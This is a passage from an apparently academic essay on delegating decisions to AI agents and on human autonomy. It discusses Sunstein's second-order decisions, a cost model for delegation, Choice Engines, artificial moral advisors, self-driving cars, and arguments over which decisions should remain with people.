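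Sunstein's argument is weaker where nobody has expressed a wish to delegate. He thinks it is reasonable in some contexts to infer that people would choose not to choose if asked. A shopping service could then justify switching on automatic purchasing for all its customers by inferring that busy people would want it. Even if that were true of most of them, the company would have chosen to delegate for them. The customers might be better off, but they would not have exercised meta-autonomy.

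### Strategies for avoiding decisions

Handing decisions to a machine is one of many ways to avoid making them one at a time. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) catalogue the alternatives in *Second-Order Decisions*, where they define a second-order decision as the choice of a strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them easier. They note that the term does not quite parallel "second-order desire", because a second-order decision concerns how to deal with a set of later choices before they arise.

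They distinguish eight strategies, which can overlap, and sort them by how much thought each requires in advance and how much at the moment of choice. The table applies their scheme to a frequent traveler.

| Strategy | Example for a frequent traveller | Burden before the choice | Burden at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | never fly before 7 a.m. | high | low |
| Presumption | use the usual airline unless there is a strong reason not to | high | low |
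| Standard | spend a "reasonable" amount on hotels | low or high | low, though some judgement remains |
| Routine | take the same train every Monday | high | low |
| Small steps | try a new airline on one short trip | low | low |
| Picking | take the first acceptable flight on the list | low | low |
| Heuristic | go by the airline's reputation | low | low |
| Delegation | ask someone else to book | low | high, but mostly for the delegate |

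Taking on a high burden both before a choice and during it is normally a bad idea. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give as examples Hamlet, characters in Henry James novels, and dysfunctional governments.

Their distinction between a presumption and a rule with exceptions is useful for instructing machines. The two look similar but differ when information is missing. Under the rule "book the Grand Hotel except when there is building work", the booker has to find out about building work before booking. Under a presumption in favour of the Grand Hotel, the booker may go ahead unless evidence of building work turns up. An agent following the rule would have to check every time and might keep asking its user questions. An agent following the presumption would be faster but would occasionally book a noisy room.

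Delegation is the only strategy in the table that leaves most of the work at the moment of choice to someone else, which can be unfair. Sunstein's 2023 revision of *Second-Order Decisions* gives the example of a husband who leaves every decision about the household and children to his wife, which raises a question of justice even if she agrees. Delegating to software instead of to John largely avoids this problem.

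Delegating to a machine also changes when the effort is needed. A software agent can compare hundreds of fares with little effort from anyone, so the high burden at the moment of choice almost disappears. But a new agent may need detailed instructions, while a friend already knows a good deal about the traveller. Delegating to a machine can therefore resemble setting a rule, with most of the effort at the start. In practice people mix the strategies. A traveller might give her agent a price limit (a rule) and a favourite airline (a presumption), and let it settle everything else.

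According to Sunstein, people should consider delegating when a suitable and trustworthy delegate is available and they have some reason not to make the decision themselves. That reason can be personal, as when a friend of his, a behavioural economist, asked him to choose where they would have lunch because he hated deciding. But Sunstein also lists complications. Deciding whether to delegate, and to whom, takes effort. The delegate may pass the task on to another, as an AI agent may do when it calls on other software. In technical fields, a delegate's decisions may contain controversial value judgements that are hard for others to spot.

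Control over the delegate is a further problem. Sunstein notes that the person who delegates can keep the final say and treat the delegate as an adviser, and will usually retain the power to end the arrangement. A human delegate who knows this has an incentive to do well. Software has no such incentive, although the company that sells it may worry about losing a customer. The power to end the arrangement is thus less likely to improve a machine's day-to-day performance, and the user has to rely more on noticing mistakes.

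### When delegating costs less

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest that rational people choose among the strategies by trying to minimise the sum of the costs of making decisions and the costs of errors, though they call this generalisation somewhat crude.

A woman who runs a small office orders supplies 200 times a year and is considering an AI agent for the job. She measures all costs in minutes of her time. If she decides herself, each order takes effort c, and she makes a mistake with probability p, which costs her L to put right. If she delegates, she spends S setting up the agent and r reviewing each order, and the agent makes a mistake with probability q. For n orders, delegating is cheaper if

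n(c + pL) > S + n(r + qL).

Suppose that each of her 200 orders takes her 2 minutes and that she gets 5% of them wrong, losing 40 minutes per mistake. The agent takes 60 minutes to set up and half a minute per order to review, and it gets 6% wrong. Deciding herself takes 200 × (2 + 0.05 × 40) = 800 minutes. Delegating takes 60 + 200 × (0.5 + 0.06 × 40) = 640 minutes. She should delegate, even though the agent makes more mistakes than she does, because it saves her more time than its extra mistakes lose.

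| Situation | Deciding herself | Delegating | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error costs 40 | 800 | 640 | delegating |
| An error costs 400 | 4,400 | 4,960 | deciding herself |
| An error costs 40, and she values each decision at 1 | 600 | 640 | deciding herself |

If an error wastes 400 minutes, perhaps because the wrong part stops all work for most of a day, delegating takes more time per order than it saves. The break-even point is a loss of 120 minutes per error. The number of orders matters too. If an error wastes 40 minutes, delegating saves 1.1 minutes per order, so it takes 55 orders to recover the time spent setting up the agent. At 400 minutes, no number of orders would make delegating worthwhile.

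High stakes are a reason not to delegate here only because the agent makes more errors than she does. In a chapter on algorithms in *Decisions about Decisions* (2023), Sunstein argues that well-designed algorithms should be able to avoid many cognitive biases. If the agent got 4% of orders wrong, then at a loss of 400 the total would be 3,360 minutes if she delegated and 4,400 if she decided herself. The advice to keep important decisions and delegate trivial ones therefore depends on who makes fewer mistakes.

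A requirement to review each order could also make delegation pointless or make it safe enough to be worthwhile, depending on how many errors the reviewer catches. If she spent 1.3 minutes per order instead of half a minute and caught nothing extra, the advantage of delegating when the loss is 40 would disappear. But if the extra attention halved the agent's error rate to 3%, delegating would take 560 minutes at the lower stakes and 2,720 at the higher, less than the alternative in both cases.

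The last row of the table includes the value she may place on choosing supplies herself, which an efficiency calculation might leave out. She may enjoy it, or feel that it is part of running her own office. If making each decision is worth one minute to her, the net burden of deciding falls by 200 minutes, to 600, and she should keep making the decisions. The same is true for any value above 0.8 minutes per order. Such a preference need not be irrational, even if it resembles what *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) describes as preferring human decision-makers although algorithms generally outperform them.

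The example makes the costs look more comparable than they are. In the 2023 version, Sunstein warns that "sum" should not suggest a straightforward cost-benefit analysis, because no single scale covers time, boredom, guilt and regret. He treats responsibility separately. People sometimes want to make a decision themselves, or to be rid of it, even if that leads to a worse decision. The example gives the office manager's wish to decide a value of 1 for convenience, but she may have no such figure in mind.

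This difficulty supports leaving the choice with her. The software company may know the agent's error rate better than she does, and perhaps her own too. But it doesn't know how a mistake would affect her week or how much she cares about choosing the supplies herself, and small differences in either can change the answer. She can still get the calculation wrong. If she delegates when an error loses her 400 minutes, she wastes 560 minutes a year, but the decision is still hers, just as Sarah's decision to delegate is still her own when John comes back with the wrong groceries.

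### Delegating out of necessity

Prunkl raises an objection to her own example. If Sarah had no time to shop and no choice but to ask John, it is doubtful that she delegated voluntarily. Voluntariness was one of the two conditions for saying that she kept her autonomy.

Prunkl replies that dependence is a normal part of life. People depend on fire, on electricity and on each other, and if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would be autonomous. She expects dependence on AI to grow a great deal as automation spreads, and does not see this as a problem in itself. She thinks a given dependence should be judged by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible.

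The reply refutes the claim that needing help is incompatible with autonomy. But it shifts the subject from choice to legitimacy, and a dependence can be legitimate without being voluntary. An unconscious patient, for example, legitimately depends on an ambulance crew without having chosen to. Prunkl also gives no test of legitimacy beyond pointing to the freedoms and opportunities that a society considers fundamental.

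Two office workers might both let an agent answer their email because they can't keep up. The first has taken on too many projects that interest her. The second worker's employer tripled the number of messages she must answer and would fire her if she fell behind. They are equally short of time, but the second worker's shortage comes from someone who has power over her and benefits when she gives in. It would be odd to call her use of the agent an exercise of the power to decide what to delegate. At most she exercises a small part of that power, if she can choose which agent to use or which messages to answer herself.

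Defenders of willing delegation can accept this, because their position allows for some unfree delegations. They claim only that being short of time, skill or energy does not by itself make a delegation unfree, and the first worker's case supports this. They do have to give up the idea that a person's agreement is enough to show that a delegation is autonomous.

### When endorsement is manipulated

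The appeal to endorsement has its own weakness. A company that can shape what people want may also be able to shape what they want to want. An app might persuade its user that people who do their own planning are wasting their lives. She would then delegate everything to it and sincerely endorse doing so. She would pass Frankfurt's test, since the motive she acts on is the one she wants to act on.

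Dworkin answers by adding a condition called procedural independence, which requires that a person's reflection not be subverted by influences such as manipulation, deception or hypnotic suggestion. The condition deals with the app, at least in principle. It is harder to apply to milder influences, because everyone's values come partly from other people, and someone has to decide which influences subvert reflection and which merely inform it.

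Delegation makes it harder for a traveller to reflect on whether her agent serves her well, because she needs to know both what it did and what it could have done instead. If she sees only the agent's list of completed bookings, she won't know about the better flights it passed over. After two years she may even have come to like the airport hotels it chooses, simply because she isn't offered any others. She could reflect carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. Her endorsement would mean more if she sometimes compared the agent's choices with a search of her own or with another service.

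However, people can also be manipulated into keeping a decision, which is as bad as being manipulated into delegating it. A shop that profits from impulse purchases has an incentive to encourage customers to browse and decide for themselves, and a customer who resists by giving an agent a fixed shopping list may be protecting her autonomy.

The damage from manipulation spreads further when it leads someone to delegate than when it affects one decision. If someone talks the office manager into one bad order, she loses 40 minutes but can still think for herself about the other 199. Misleading her into delegating affects all 200 orders, and it may also give the manipulator control of the information she would need to reconsider. The case for willing delegation therefore requires more protection against deception when people hand over a whole class of decisions than when they make a single one.

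## The case for using machines to extend human action

People who defend willing delegation focus on whether the person chose it. Others argue that technology should expand what people can do, and that restricting it causes losses that are hard to see because they consist of things that never happen.

Floridi and colleagues hold this view while also being concerned about human control. They deny that human agency and the agency people delegate to machines are "zero-sum", in practice or in ethics, and compare AI to engines. Someone who hires an excavator does less of the digging but can build a cellar she could not have dug by hand.

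Floridi and colleagues also count underuse of AI as a harm. Fear, ignorance or misplaced concern may lead a society to regulate AI too heavily, invest too little in it, or turn against it as parts of the public turned against genetically modified crops. People then miss out on its benefits. Floridi and colleagues mention the washing machine, which freed people, particularly women, from hours of drudgery. A society that had kept it out of homes to protect the skill of washing by hand would have lost more than it gained.

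Their definitions make this argument look easier than it is. They reserve "use" for good applications and "underuse" for shortfalls that happen for the wrong reasons, so underuse is bad by definition. That doesn't help a regulator work out whether a particular rule causes underuse or prevents overuse. A rule that a person must confirm every non-refundable booking would take up some of travellers' time and save some of them from paying for a room in the wrong city. Floridi and colleagues are right that such a rule has a drawback, but the regulator still has to weigh it against the benefit.

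### Constraints people choose for themselves

A machine can also extend what people do by helping them stick to their own plans. A nudge changes how options are presented so that people are more likely to pick one of them, without removing any. Floridi and colleagues call it "self-nudging" when people nudge themselves, for example by setting an alarm clock or by not buying chocolate because they are on a diet. They consider it the best form of nudging and the only one that preserves autonomy.

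A person's use of an alarm fits meta-autonomy well. She decides in advance how the device will influence a later decision, but she can still switch it off, unlike Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast.

Floridi and colleagues imagine an algorithmic system that encourages a whole society to cut its emissions, and they describe it as a self-imposed choice. If a majority votes for the system, it may be as legitimate as any other law, but a citizen who voted against it has had it imposed on her by others.

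They also warn that people may change their habits to suit the routines that automation needs, without planning or wanting to. A family might start eating at five because the shopping agent gets cheaper deliveries at four, though nobody in the family, and perhaps nobody at the company, intended the change.

### Taking over a decision or improving it

Machines can extend human action in two ways. They can take over a decision and free the person for other aims, as when an agent does her weekly shopping. They can also improve the decisions she still makes herself, for example by showing her which eggs are really free-range.

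Neither is certain to make her more autonomous. In a 2021 article on social robots (robots that interact with people), the philosopher Paul Formosa pairs each possible benefit to autonomy with an opposite risk. Fossa (2024) summarises the pairs in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*.

| | How a robot may enhance autonomy | How it may inhibit autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | the user can set and pursue ends she values more | fewer valuable ends remain open to her |
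| Skills | she gets better at the skills that autonomy requires | she fails to develop those skills or to keep them up |
| Authenticity | her choices fit her own convictions better | the robot pushes her towards choices that are less her own |

The worst case in Formosa's account is a robot that deceives, manipulates or coerces its users, making them dependent and treating them as a means to someone else's ends.

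The same machine behaviour can extend a person's action or restrict it. A robot that cooks dinner frees a man who finds cooking dull, but if he loves to cook and the robot does it by default before he gets home, it takes away something he values. An engineer could not tell the two cases apart by examining the robot, because they differ in what the man cares about and whether anyone asked him. The case for extending human action therefore depends on meta-autonomy more than its supporters tend to say.

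### An adviser that applies the user's own values

The most ambitious proposal for improving people's own decisions concerns moral decisions. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the example of someone who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup, but doesn't know what it is made of or where a particular bin's contents end up. She often picks the wrong bin and so falls short of her own standards.

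Their remedy is software they call an artificial moral advisor. The user supplies moral criteria, and the software gathers the relevant facts and works out which option fits the criteria best. It could also rank the other options by how well they fit.

Giubilini and Savulescu model the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, but the advisor's verdict depends on the user's principles. Its advice "you ought to eat at this restaurant" is short for "if you want to reduce animal suffering, you ought to eat here". Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the advisor would therefore respect people's moral autonomy and even enhance it, because it would help them live by their own principles more successfully.

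This is convincing for the cup, where the user supplies the value and the software supplies only facts. But many people can't state their principles precisely. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor could question them about different situations and infer a set of rules from the answers. Suppose a user says she avoids restaurants that serve factory-farmed meat. The software has to guess whether she would also object to leather shoes, and if she follows the guess without thinking about it, part of her morality comes from the software.

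Giubilini and Savulescu go further and imagine ready-made versions, such as a Catholic advisor for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know which principles apply. These users choose the tradition and delegate much of the rest to the experts who programmed the advisor.

Advice the user dislikes may be the most useful kind. Suppose a woman wants to give to charity in the most effective and impartial way, and the software advises her to give away half her income. She may settle on a third, or decide that she doesn't accept such a demanding theory after all. Philosophers call the result of this mutual adjustment between principles and judgements "reflective equilibrium". She reaches it herself, and the software only shows her what her principles imply.

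Giubilini and Savulescu would limit which of a user's values the advisor applies. They want experts to build in basic "moral filters" so that it gives no advice on how to kill or steal, and they compare these filters to the limits that liberal societies already enforce. They also hope the advisor might become a persuader that moves people towards more objective moral codes. Their argument about autonomy does not cover that role, because it assumes that the advisor takes the user's principles as given.

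Critics doubt that such software should give verdicts at all. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) raise the risk of deskilling and argue that inspiring people to act well improves them morally more than telling them what to do. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a further objection, that people's values keep changing with their experiences and surroundings. A rule that the advisor inferred from a user's answers at 25 may no longer reflect her values at 40. The software could ask her again, but it would need a way to determine when to do so.

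### Choice Engines

Sunstein defends people's freedom not to choose, and he also wants AI to help them when they do choose. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that "Choice Engines" can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome biases and a lack of information. An earlier essay, *Brave New World?* (2024), describes a Choice Engine that asks people about themselves and their preferences and then recommends one or more options. For example, if someone wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge, the engine would list the models that qualify.

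Sunstein supports using AI mainly because measures aimed at everyone often affect the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people without it, who need the help more. Many people also dislike graphic warnings on sugary drinks, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A personalised AI engine could help those who want help and leave the others alone.

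Sunstein is especially concerned with harm that people do to their future selves. He cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents in the purchase price, even after the researchers had discounted the fuel costs for the delay. If a car cost $2,000 more than its rival but saved $5,000 in fuel, discounted in the same way, those buyers would value the saving at only $800 to $1,950. They would buy the rival and end up $3,000 worse off. A Choice Engine could show them the full saving or label the efficient car "Best For You".

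Engines vary in how paternalistic they are. One that only lists suitable options is not paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic engine might show an "Are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks before an employee could choose a pension plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one would allow only the plan it rated best.

Some engines would serve their makers instead of their users. To illustrate the danger, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. It listed ten techniques, including showing customers far more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price. Sunstein therefore wants governments to adapt consumer protection law to AI. In particular, he suggests legal limits on hidden features, such as undisclosed fees, and on options that are clearly "dominated", meaning worse than an available alternative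 in some way and better in none.

### When the engine works well

These safeguards deal with engines that are dishonest or badly made. The Cosmos Institute, which trains people to build AI for human flourishing, replied to *Liberal AI* with *Brave New Nudge*. The reply objects to engines that work as intended, steering people towards what they would choose with adequate information and no biases. Somebody has to decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference, and in practice the engine does. The user then adopts a standard she did not set, and feels she is getting what she really wanted.

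Cosmos Institute calls this "constitutional drift" and argues that it reinforces itself. Just as the traveller came to like her agent's airport hotels, the user gradually comes to want what the engine recommends. Her judgement may also weaken from lack of practice, which would make her right to opt out less useful.

The car example shows how much depends on distinguishing mistakes from preferences. Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence on car buyers conflicts. Some studies find that buyers respond strongly to fuel prices, and that telling them more about fuel economy doesn't change what they buy. A buyer who passes up the $3,000 may be short-sighted, or she may like the other car better. If she does, an engine that ranks that car lower isn't correcting a mistake but replacing her priorities with its designers'.

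The objection has less force against the laptop search, where the user sets the criteria. An engine could also reduce the problem while still correcting biases. Sunstein suggests that an engine that accounts for harm to others, such as carbon emissions, could show its ranking both with and without that harm. It could treat bias the same way, with one list based on what the buyer said she wanted and another that gives full weight to ten years of fuel costs. She could then see the correction and reject it. This would not help a buyer who has stopped looking at the first list, though it would still be available to her.

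### Agents that question the user

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, argues that people face two dangers. If they refuse AI, modern life may give them more choices than they can handle, and they lose agency. If they let AI frame their choices, their priorities may stop being their own, and they lose what Koralus calls autonomy. Prunkl treats agency as one part of autonomy, and on that account the second loss is a loss of authenticity.

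Koralus accepts that people need defaults, because nobody can think about everything, but objects to who sets them. It makes sense for a health agency to put a gruesome warning on a can of soda, but few people would pay for their own AI agent to show them one. Koralus infers that many personalised nudges would require central control of the AI.

Personalisation would also make that control harder to challenge. The label on a can is the same for every buyer, and any of them can complain about it, but if each person gets a different nudge, people have no shared experience to argue about. The personalisation that Sunstein favours therefore conflicts with the transparency he demands.

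The alternative is an agent that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that the student has faced the main questions without trying to convert her. She may well end up disagreeing with the tutor. Koralus calls the aim "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which a person's judgement would stay the same whichever relevant questions came up. If a question changes her mind by her own standards, the new view is hers, no matter who asked it.

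Koralus gives the example of a hungry person in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and who would make the same choice after long reflection. A banner showing what is popular today makes her worry about missing out, so she orders something else. The banner removed no options and may have been accurate, but it led her to a choice she would not stand by if she thought about it.

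The person only has to respond to the questions that arise, within a range that suits the subject, since having to answer every possible question would paralyse her. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't need to consider whether livelier friends are dining elsewhere. Koralus wants agents to draw the appropriate questions from communities that have thought about the subject, adapt them to the user, and protect her privacy strictly enough that she can think freely.

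The main difficulty is that an agent can steer people by choosing which questions to ask. An agent that always asks about fuel costs and never about the pleasure of driving will lead many people to buy hybrids. Koralus concedes that a manipulator can look like a philosopher, and requires the agent itself to aim at the truth, which a user would find hard to verify. As an early sign that the goal is realistic, Koralus cites a 2024 study in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The study shows that such conversations can change people's minds, but those changes may not be autonomous, even if they last.

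Questions also take time, so the method suits decisions that are rare and important, or that govern many others. The decision to delegate is often one of these. Before an agent takes over a traveller's bookings for a year, it might ask her which mistakes would bother her most and whether she would rather plan some trips herself.

### Who gains and who loses when cars drive themselves

In driving, the two ways of extending human action conflict. Emergency braking, lane warnings and fatigue alarms improve a person's own driving, while full automation takes over the driving so that she can do something else. She can't have both on the same stretch of road, because the first kind of help requires her to drive.

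In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) find this conflict within a single principle from a 2020 report by experts appointed by the European Commission. Under it, designers should protect both people's capacity to decide about their movements and their capacity to pursue their own idea of a good life. Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that these two demands favour different car designs.

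Deciding about one's movements includes deciding how fast to go, when to overtake, and how much room to leave a cyclist. These choices are partly moral, since a driver can show care or contempt for other people in each of them. Full automation takes them away from the driver, along with any say over who bears the risk when a crash is unavoidable. Even a device as simple as a speed limiter goes too far if the driver can't override it in an emergency. The demand that people decide about their own movements is therefore better met by cars in which the driver shares control with the system.

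Full automation supports people's freedom to pursue a good life better than shared control does. People who cannot drive because of a disability or old age have a harder time getting to work, to the doctor or to their friends. Shared control is little use to them because it needs someone who can drive. Licensed drivers would gain as well, with free time on the road, less stress and a wider choice of where to live, but only if they could stop watching the traffic. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point to accidents involving Tesla and Uber vehicles as evidence that drivers can't do that with current shared-control designs.

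They conclude that respect for autonomy supports both partial and full automation, and call for new designs that offer more of the benefits of each. The conflict is probably sharper for a designer or a legislator than for most individuals. A blind woman loses no choices about overtaking when she gets into a driverless car, because she never had any. A licensed driver does give up such choices, but as long as she can also use an ordinary car, she can decide before each trip whether to drive or read. She would lose that power if manual driving became too expensive to insure, or if a government banned it for safety.

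A ban might still be justified, because drivers' choices about speed and risk also endanger other people. Santoni de Sio and Fossa make a similar point about crashes, where letting each driver choose could systematically disadvantage cyclists or elderly people. The argument for leaving drivers in control is strongest where the choice mostly affects the driver.

### Choosing the route

The route is such a choice, or close to one. Fossa examines it separately, on the principle that designers should ask, for each function in a car, whether respecting the user's autonomy requires leaving her in control of it.

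Ordinary navigation systems already influence drivers, some of whom speed up to beat the predicted arrival time. Fossa also recounts an imaginary case, from Nickel and colleagues, of a driver whose needs have changed while the system's criteria have not. She trusts the recommendation, takes a road she would not have chosen, and her plans fail. She could have ignored the advice, but an automated car both picks the route and follows it, so she may never use her own judgement.

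This helps her in many ways. She can do something else on the way, reach a hospital in a town she doesn't know, and avoid traffic jams she couldn't have predicted. If all she wants is to arrive quickly, the car carries out her intention better than she could.

But people often want more than that. A passenger may wish to avoid streets where cameras collect data about her. The company that runs the car may prefer a route past shops that pay for the exposure, and she may never find out why the car went that way. Fossa suggests an interface where passengers set their own criteria for routes and explicitly accept or refuse this kind of advertising.

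Fossa points out that such settings have limits because people's preferences depend on the situation. A woman may want the car to avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, but not when she needs to get to a hospital or is late for an important meeting. If she were driving, she would change her mind. Like any rule fixed in advance, a setting works badly in situations that nobody considered when choosing it.

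The remedy is to let the blind passenger correct the route during the trip. Correcting the route, unlike braking or overtaking, takes no ability to drive. If the car announces where it is going and accepts an instruction such as "take the other bridge", she can change the route as easily as anyone else while the car continues to handle the speed, lanes and brakes.

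## The case for decisions that should stay with people

A passenger who lets a car choose the route, and corrects it when she likes, gives up little that most people would miss. But people could also let software choose their careers or sentence criminals. Some writers hold that certain decisions should stay with people, even if the people who now make them would gladly give them up. UNESCO takes a similar view of life-and-death decisions, and the Lords committee of the power to hurt. Their reasons differ, and some will last longer than others. For example, a limit that exists because machines make too many mistakes has to change when they make fewer.

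### Whether the machine is good enough

A 1979 IBM presentation included a slide warning that a computer "can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) quotes it as a warning that went unheeded. The philosopher Moor (1979) is more permissive in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, and argues that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical question that people have to settle by testing.

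Moor separates the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only the person elected has the power to. People can also give a computer the power to make decisions, which gives it control over part of their lives, so they should first find out whether it has the ability.

How to test a machine's decisions depends on the kind of decision. Some decisions, such as which horse to back, have clear standards. If a gambler keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Others, such as which career to pursue or what grade to give an essay, have fuzzy standards and no list of correct answers to check against. For these, Moor would examine the reasons given for each decision. His example is MYCIN, an early program that used more than 200 rules to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections and could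 explain how it reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

Checking a machine's reasons is less reliable now than it was with MYCIN, whose explanations came from the same rules as its advice. A language model can write a persuasive justification for a bad decision as easily as for a good one. It will give someone an equally good answer whether she asks why she should become a lawyer or why she shouldn't.

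Moor considers three rules that would keep decisions with people, and rejects them all.

| Proposed rule: computers should never make decisions that... | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
| people want to make | a computer that diagnoses illness far better than doctors, and so saves many lives |
| people make more competently | factory work or long space flights so dull or dangerous that sparing people is worth some loss of quality |
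| people cannot override | computer-driven cars that are much safer, except when people take over from them |

The last row conflicts with the decide-to-delegate model, which requires that people can in principle override any delegation. In Moor's example, accidents rise sharply whenever drivers intervene, which he thinks makes a persuasive case for locking them out of the controls. A driver without controls could still sell the car or campaign to change the law. But unlike a pilot using autopilot, she could not take back the decision the moment she wanted to.

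*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that the risks to people grow as users cede more control. It opposes building agents that can write and run their own code without human constraints. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

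Much of the case for keeping decisions with people rests on doubts about agents' competence, so it would weaken as agents improved, though more slowly than their error rates fell. An agent that controls more can do more damage when it fails. If wider control makes each failure ten times as harmful, the agent has to fail less than a tenth as often before the expected damage falls. Hardly any error rate would be low enough for a decision where a mistake could start a nuclear war.

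### Who sets the priorities

Moor does think one kind of decision should always stay with people, namely what our basic goals and values are and how they rank against each other. These values include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. People can check whether a medical program is good by asking whether it saves lives. If the program could replace that aim with another, such as the welfare of computers, they would have nothing left to check it against. This limit applies however capable the machine is. Moor also thinks it is a small burden, because people rarely change their basic values.

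Deborah Johnson, another founder of computer ethics, replies in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that values are too closely intertwined with computer decisions for people to reserve choices about values for themselves. A case in Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* supports her. A bank may design a system for assessing borrowers mainly to avoid bad loans, and accept that it will also turn away people who would have repaid.

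Suppose a bank can screen loan applicants using one of two settings. The first rejects 50 applicants who would default and 100 who would repay, while the second rejects 30 who would default and 20 who would repay. Under the second setting, the bank lends to 20 more people who would default and 80 more who would repay. Which setting is better depends on how much the bank's losses matter compared with the plans of the people it refuses, and no fact about the borrowers can determine that.

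Moor could answer that the bank's managers chose the setting and the computer only applied it. That answer works if they knew what the setting meant when they chose it. If the system learned its threshold from old loan files and nobody checked it, no person set the priority. Moor's exception covers the ranking of values as well as the values themselves, which makes it much broader than he suggests. For example, choosing whether a driverless car slows to 20 miles an hour or 15 outside a school involves weighing its passengers' time against the children's safety.

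Johnson therefore seems right to object that nobody can separate decisions about values from the rest and hand over only the rest. But the principle still holds if it means that people should set the priorities a machine applies and be able to find out what those priorities are.

### What a defendant or patient is owed

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. He wanted to keep computers out of courts and psychiatry however well they performed. In a passage that Moor quotes, he accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right, but only on bases "no human being should be willing to accept". He thought any intelligence a computer acquired would be alien to human concerns.

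Moor replies that an outsider can be competent. A visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer can contain a great deal of knowledge about infections without ever having had one. Moor sees no reason in principle to call a computer a worse judge if it can support its rulings with detailed precedents and an excellent theory of justice.

This is a good answer to a claim about skill, but a defendant may be owed something besides a correct sentence. Susienka argues that when a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save her, she deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for a human life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and considers it part of the respect that judges, doctors and fellow citizens owe to the people they decide about. It is missing when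 a machine decides, even if every human expert would have agreed with the result. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions also damage their own dignity, because they stop exercising responsibility for their society.

The argument explains how a judge who willingly lets a program choose the sentence can wrong the defendant, who hasn't delegated anything.

However, the defendant also has an interest in the right result. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison four defendants in every hundred and a program only one. Three more innocent people would then go to prison so that all hundred could have a human decision, and they might not consider this respectful. Susienka wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would let the public decide which. If defendants could waive the right, those who cared most about accuracy could choose the program. The judge's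 own dignity would still be at risk, but this seems a weak reason to refuse an innocent defendant the more accurate court. A human decision also doesn't guarantee the respect that Susienka describes, since a judge who spends two minutes on each file bears very little moral weight.

### Choices with no best option to find

A machine can't be better at finding the right answer if there isn't one. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, deliberately sets aside AI's errors and biases and assumes that it draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist. He then asks what it could do for someone who wants to choose rationally. On the standard theory, she should estimate how likely each outcome of an option is and how much she would value it, and choose the option with the highest expected value:

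expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ,

where p is the probability of an outcome and v its value to her. AI can help with many such choices, for example by finding options she had missed or improving her estimate of the chance of rain.

The method fails when two options are "on a par", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician, which represents helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't equal either. If they were, an extra $100 a year for physicians would settle the choice, but for most people torn between the two it wouldn't.

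Chang thinks that a person in this position can *commit* to an option, which means making one of its features her own reason for choosing it. For example, she might resolve to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. She can also *drift*, which means picking an option without making such a commitment. Villiger concludes that a machine can't commit for her. If she asks ChatGPT which career to take and just follows the answer, she has no reason of her own for the choice. But she may recognise a reason she cares about in the answer and adopt it. If she only wants to drift, she can let the machine pick for her, just as she could toss a coin.

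Software that learns people's preferences from their behaviour may also hide such choices from them. A woman who commits to tennis over football will choose tennis every week, as she would if she had always liked it more. The software can't tell the two cases apart, so it may present tennis to her as a settled preference when she could still make up her mind.

Villiger reaches a similar conclusion about choices that change the person who makes them, such as having a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what being a parent is worth to them until they are parents, and by then they may value different things. Bioethicists have proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", which would use a patient's emails and posts to estimate what treatment she would want if she couldn't say. A similar program might count how many baby videos a woman watches. But to predict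 whether she would enjoy parenthood, it would need a rule such as "people who watch more of them enjoy parenthood more", which has to come from other people's lives because she has never been a parent. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle how much she should favour what she wants now over what she would want as a mother.

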